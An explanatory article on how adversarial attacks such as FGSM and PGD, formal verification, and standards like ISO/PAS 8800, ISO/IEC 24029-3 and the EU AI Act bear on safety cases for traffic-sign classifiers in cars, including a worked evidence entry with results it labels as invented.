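A single FGSM image that the classifier gets wrong disproves the claim that it correctly classifies every image within 8 grey levels of a 32 × 32 crop. Anyone with the saved image and the weights can confirm the error by running the classifier again, without estimating a probability or trusting the attack code. A correct answer does very little to establish the claim, because there are about 10 to the power of 3,780 images in that range. Even a million runs of PGD with 100 steps each would check at most 100 million of them.

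If a classifier misreads 545 of the 1,000 signs in a test set under FGSM at ε = 8 grey levels, then changes of at most 8 grey levels per pixel can cause errors on at least 54.5% of those signs.

| Claim in the safety case | What FGSM contributes | What would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier mislabels this altered stop sign | Proof, from one saved image | The same image |
| At least 54.5% of these signs have an error within 8 grey levels | Proof, from the count of failures | The same images |
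| This sign has no error within 8 grey levels | It can only disprove the claim | Formal verification |
| The classifier misreads fewer than 1 in 1,000 signs in use | Nothing | A representative sample of signs |
| Nobody can make the car miss a stop sign by altering it | Very little in either direction | Physical attacks on the complete car, which can also only disprove it |

### How a verifier proves that no error exists

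Formal verification replaces the search for an error with a calculation that covers every image in the budget. This calculation is easy for the toy stop-sign classifier. A change of 8 grey levels can lower its score by at most 0.96, so a stop sign that starts with a score of 2 cannot fall below 1.04, and the classifier will label every image within the budget "stop". For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the worst case exactly, so passing the FGSM test on an image proves that no change within the budget can cause an error on that image.

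Deep networks are harder because their units switch on and off. Suppose two ReLU units depend on the same quantity u, which ranges from −1 to 1 as the image varies within the budget. The first outputs u when u is positive, the second outputs −u when u is negative, and each outputs zero otherwise. The network classifies the image as "stop" if the sum of the two outputs is less than 1.5.

A quick verifier works out the range of each unit separately. Each unit's output can reach 1, so the verifier calculates that the score might fall to −0.5 and cannot certify the image. But the two units are never on together, so the true minimum is 0.5. A more thorough verifier handles positive and negative u as separate cases and proves that the answer is always "stop". However, each unit that could be either on or off can double the number of cases, so fifty such units could produce about 10<sup>15</sup>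 cases.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an image that has an error. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches an answer. The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 (ISO/IEC, 2025) notes that formal methods can give guarantees but may leave some properties undecided. Statistical methods can search more widely and produce counterexamples, but without a guarantee. FGSM and PGD are statistical methods in this division.

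### An early verifier on German signs

*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) introduced DLV, one of the first verifiers for image classifiers. DLV selects some of the values inside a network, moves them up and down in fixed steps, and checks whether any combination changes the label. If one does, it converts that combination back into an image.

On GTSRB images resized to 32 × 32 pixels, DLV took about 20 minutes to alter a stop sign so that the network classified it as a speed limit of 30, with 79% confidence. It took seconds to alter a speed limit of 80 so that the network classified it as 30, with 99% confidence.

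These changes were larger than those in a typical FGSM test. The distances Huang and colleagues report for FGSM match averages per pixel value. If they measured the signs in the same way, the root-mean-square change was about 48 grey levels for the stop sign and about 15 for the other sign, so at least one pixel value in each image changed by at least that much. A classifier could make both errors and still make none when every pixel value changes by at most 8 grey levels.

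They compared DLV with FGSM on 500 handwritten digits, not on traffic signs:

| Method | Setting | Success rate | Root-mean-square change, 0-to-1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε = 0.1 | 17.5% | 0.08 |
| FGSM | ε = 0.2 | 70.9% | 0.15 |
| FGSM | ε = 0.4 | 97.2% | 0.32 |
| DLV | Up to 75 internal values | 52.3% | 0.19 |
| DLV | Up to 150 internal values | 79% | 0.22 |
| DLV | Up to 450 internal values | 98% | 0.27 |

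At the highest success rates, DLV needed somewhat smaller changes than FGSM. A third method, which makes large changes to a few pixels, did better than both, with 99% success and an average change of 0.11. The comparison does not measure how many errors FGSM missed within its own limit on pixel changes, because the other two methods could change single pixels by much more.

DLV's guarantee also depends on an exhaustive search, which requires steps so fine that no error can lie between two of them. Huang and colleagues write that computing such steps is not practical. In their example of a network with only two inputs, DLV checked one point and eight neighbours, all with the same label, and reported the point as safe for those steps, although the region contained errors. DLV found one when it searched the next layer. In a test on a large ImageNet network, DLV reported a street-sign photograph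 as safe after varying up to 20,000 of the 3.2 million values in one layer, or 0.6%.

Anyone who receives a certificate from a verifier should check which images and changes it covers, and whether the method is sound for all of them. Even a perfect certificate applies to only one photograph and one perturbation budget, so it offers no assurance about other stop signs or about fog.

Verifiers can also test robustness to fog, if a formula describes it. In 2025 a worked example for BSI, the British standards body, used DeepCert to measure how much simulated haze a sign detector could tolerate. DeepCert combines testing with formal verification. One number sets the amount of haze, so there is far less to search than with 3,072 independent pixel values. The detector met its accuracy target up to a haze level of 0.5.

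### A stop-sign argument under ISO/PAS 8800

The example comes from Hawkins (2025), *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends two older road vehicle standards to AI. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken chip, and ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a camera that cannot detect a sign in low sun.

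Hawkins starts with the number of stop signs that a vehicle is allowed to miss per 1,000 miles and converts it into an allowed probability of missing each sign. For example, if a car passes 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles and is allowed to miss one every 100,000 miles, it can miss 1 in 20,000 signs. To show this with about 95% confidence, a team would need to test about 60,000 independent signs without a miss. FGSM results cannot shorten that test, because FGSM does not sample the signs that a car will encounter.

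The car sees each sign in many frames, so the requirements for the detector are much looser than the one for the vehicle:

- It must detect a stop sign correctly in 95% of frames within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must avoid reporting one in more than 99% of frames.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

At 30 frames a second, the second requirement would still allow a false stop sign about every three seconds. The argument therefore relies on the software that combines the frames, and that software needs its own evidence.

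Hawkins requires a mean average precision (a combined score for finding, locating and labelling signs) of at least 0.90 across several levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. People who did not develop the model assemble the final test set and add difficult combinations, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. Adversarial attacks do not appear in any of the requirements.

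The data in the example leave a gap in the safety argument. The car is for British roads, but the dataset is about 52,000 images of German signs in 43 classes. The team removes signs that do not exist in Britain, but this does not supply the British signs missing from the German data, even though another requirement is that the data include equal numbers of every sign in the British regulations. A reviewer could reasonably reject this part of the argument, however well the classifier did under FGSM.

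ISO (2024) explains in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 that AI uses vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements, so each project has to build its own argument. The detailed contents list in ISO's August 2024 draft has headings for distributional shift and out-of-distribution data, but none for adversarial inputs. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026.

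This framework does not give manufacturers a pass mark for FGSM, and they may not have one for ordinary errors either. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already translated the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, this has not happened for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in some conditions but may ask the driver to take over.

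*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) found no strict criteria in the first edition of ISO 21448 for adversarial examples or for images unlike the training data. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, specifies what a safety case must address but leaves performance targets to developers.

### The draft standard that names FGSM

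ISO/IEC 24029-3 comes closest to describing an FGSM test. Its December 2025 draft defines the measure of adversarial robustness as the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum perturbation, and gives FGSM and PGD as examples of suitable methods. An organisation has to choose a threshold for the drop in accuracy before the assessment and justify it. If accuracy drops by less than the threshold, the organisation is to consider the system robust in that respect.

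This rule has a serious weakness when the attack is FGSM or another one-step method. With a threshold of five points, the adversarially trained ImageNet network of 2016 would have passed on a one-step attack, although an iterative attack with the same perturbation limit made it misclassify nearly every photograph. The final standard would be much safer if it required the result of the strongest of several attacks, and reviewers can require this until then.

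Other parts of the ISO/IEC draft are more useful. It requires test data that represent the intended domain, and regular checks with new data once the system is in use. Testers must measure each disturbance separately and then try meaningful combinations. The draft also recommends a new assessment when a network moves to hardware with different numerical precision. This matters for cars because engineers often compress a network to run on a small chip, and FGSM images computed on the original weights are then only a transfer attack on the compressed one.

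NIST's 2025 report on adversarial machine learning classifies attacks and defences and gives them common names. A tester can use it to describe a threat, but it does not provide a pass mark.

### The EU AI Act and vehicle regulations

The European Union's AI Act treats accidental errors and attacks separately. On the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its environment. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, calls for measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". The article does not name a particular attack or set a minimum accuracy, but providers must declare their accuracy figures in the instructions for use.

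An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I.

The Act lists cars in Annex I, but in a part that it mostly leaves to existing vehicle law. Under Article 2(2), Article 15 does not apply directly to a vehicle that needs EU type approval, the official permission to sell a model. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new type-approval rules. The Act will therefore not require an adversarial test for a car's sign classifier in August 2028 unless those rules introduce one.

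Vehicle regulations and standards give little guidance on adversarial attacks. Yuxing Gao reviewed four of them in *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis at TU Delft supported by the Dutch vehicle authority. UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity gives attacks on sensors only limited coverage. UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping sets performance standards for sensors but does not explicitly address adversarial attacks. Gao found similar gaps in the engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434 and in the EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles.

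| Text | Adversarial inputs | Data from the operating environment | Threshold for attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No heading for them in the 2024 draft | Headings on distributional shift and unfamiliar data | None; each project makes its own argument |
| ISO 21448, first edition | No strict criteria | No strict criteria for unfamiliar data | None |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3, 2025 draft | Names FGSM and PGD | Representative test data and checks in use | The organisation sets one in advance |
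| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Names adversarial examples, under cybersecurity | Resilience to errors in the environment | None |

### A model evidence entry

Because the standards leave so much unspecified, the team has to state in the safety case exactly what it tested. The following example uses invented results for version 4.2 of a classifier.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version 4.2 makes severe errors on legible signs after changes of 2 grey levels. At 8 grey levels, at most 20.3% of the test signs are free of errors. |
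| Threat | Someone who knows the weights and can alter the cropped image just before classification |
| Test data | 1,000 crops, each of a different physical sign, from German roads in daylight. The team kept them out of training. Three people could read every altered sign. |
| Budget | ε = 2, 4 and 8 grey levels for each colour value, on the 0-to-255 scale |
| Attacks | FGSM with true and predicted labels; PGD with 200 steps and ten random starts; AutoAttack; the Boundary Attack; transfer images from two other networks |
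| Result before attack | 985 correct |
| Correct under FGSM alone | 871 at ε = 2, 702 at ε = 4, 455 at ε = 8 |
| Correct under every attack | 796 at ε = 2, 536 at ε = 4, 203 at ε = 8 |
| Severity at ε = 2 | 7 severe errors, 92 minor and 105 harmless, counting the worst error found for each sign |
| Pass mark, set before the test | No severe errors at ε = 2 |
| Outcome | Failed. The team reports the weakness to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. |
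| What the entry does not show | How often the classifier misreads signs in use; whether a sticker or projected light would fool the car; whether the detector would find the sign; how the compressed network in the car behaves; whether the 203 remaining signs are free of errors |

The claim uses "at most" because a stronger attack could only lower the 20.3% figure. A team that ran FGSM alone would have reported 45.5%, more than twice as high. The choice of attacks could also have changed whether the classifier passed. If the pass mark had been an accuracy drop of less than 15 points at ε = 2, the classifier would have passed under FGSM alone, with a drop of 11.4 points, but failed under all the attacks together, with a drop of 18.9.

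The team chose the pass mark in this entry without a standard to follow, reasoning that a change too faint for a driver to notice should never cause a severe error. Another team might choose a different mark. Either team would have to record its reason before seeing the results, because it is easy to justify afterwards whatever perturbation budget the classifier happens to pass.

A safety case can still include a failed test result. Hawkins describes how teams have to report known weaknesses to the people responsible for the wider system, who can then add protection. A stored map or a vote over several frames might catch version 4.2's errors, but the safety case needs evidence that this protection works under the same attack, including when the attacker alters every frame.

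The line about the detector matters because attacks on a complete sign reader can cause failures that a classifier test misses. Gao attacked a public sign detector by estimating its gradients from its outputs. Of 2,626 detection results, 1,053 were failures, and 94% of those were signs that the detector no longer found. The detector had only three broad labels (prohibitory, mandatory and danger), so the test could not count a 30 misread as an 80, and wrong labels look rarer than they would be in a car. An entry like the one above would still have left out most of these failures, because its test starts with a crop that already contains a sign.

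### Safety or security?

The example lists a threat, which is normal in a security assessment but less common in a safety case. Engineers disagree about which of the two should cover robustness to tiny perturbations.

There are good arguments for treating adversarial vulnerability as a safety matter. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a report on AI and functional safety, includes it among the risk factors, and the 24029-3 draft treats adversarial robustness as part of how a system performs within its intended domain. If a network misclassifies a clear stop sign after its pixels change by 2 grey levels, the error is a defect in what the network learned, whoever triggers it. ISO 21448 covers such defects, in which, as Tambon and colleagues put it, an algorithm works as its developers trained it to but not as they intended.

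The argument for treating these perturbations as a security problem rests on how often they occur. Safety engineers can estimate how often a lens gets dirty or snow covers a sign. Tiny perturbations in the worst direction almost never occur naturally, as the coin-toss calculation for the toy classifier showed, so their actual frequency depends on whether someone has the access and motive to create them. Article 15 of the AI Act follows this logic by listing adversarial examples with data poisoning and other attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes adversarial robustness from non-adversarial robustness, which often concerns distribution shift.

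The security view is more convincing for any claim about an attacker. An intruder who can edit the crop could also replace it, so a security engineer would first protect the connection between the camera and the classifier.

The safety engineers should record the result as a known weakness of the classifier but leave it out of the calculation of how often the car will miss a sign. The security team can use the same saved images to support a claim about what an intruder with access to the camera feed could do.
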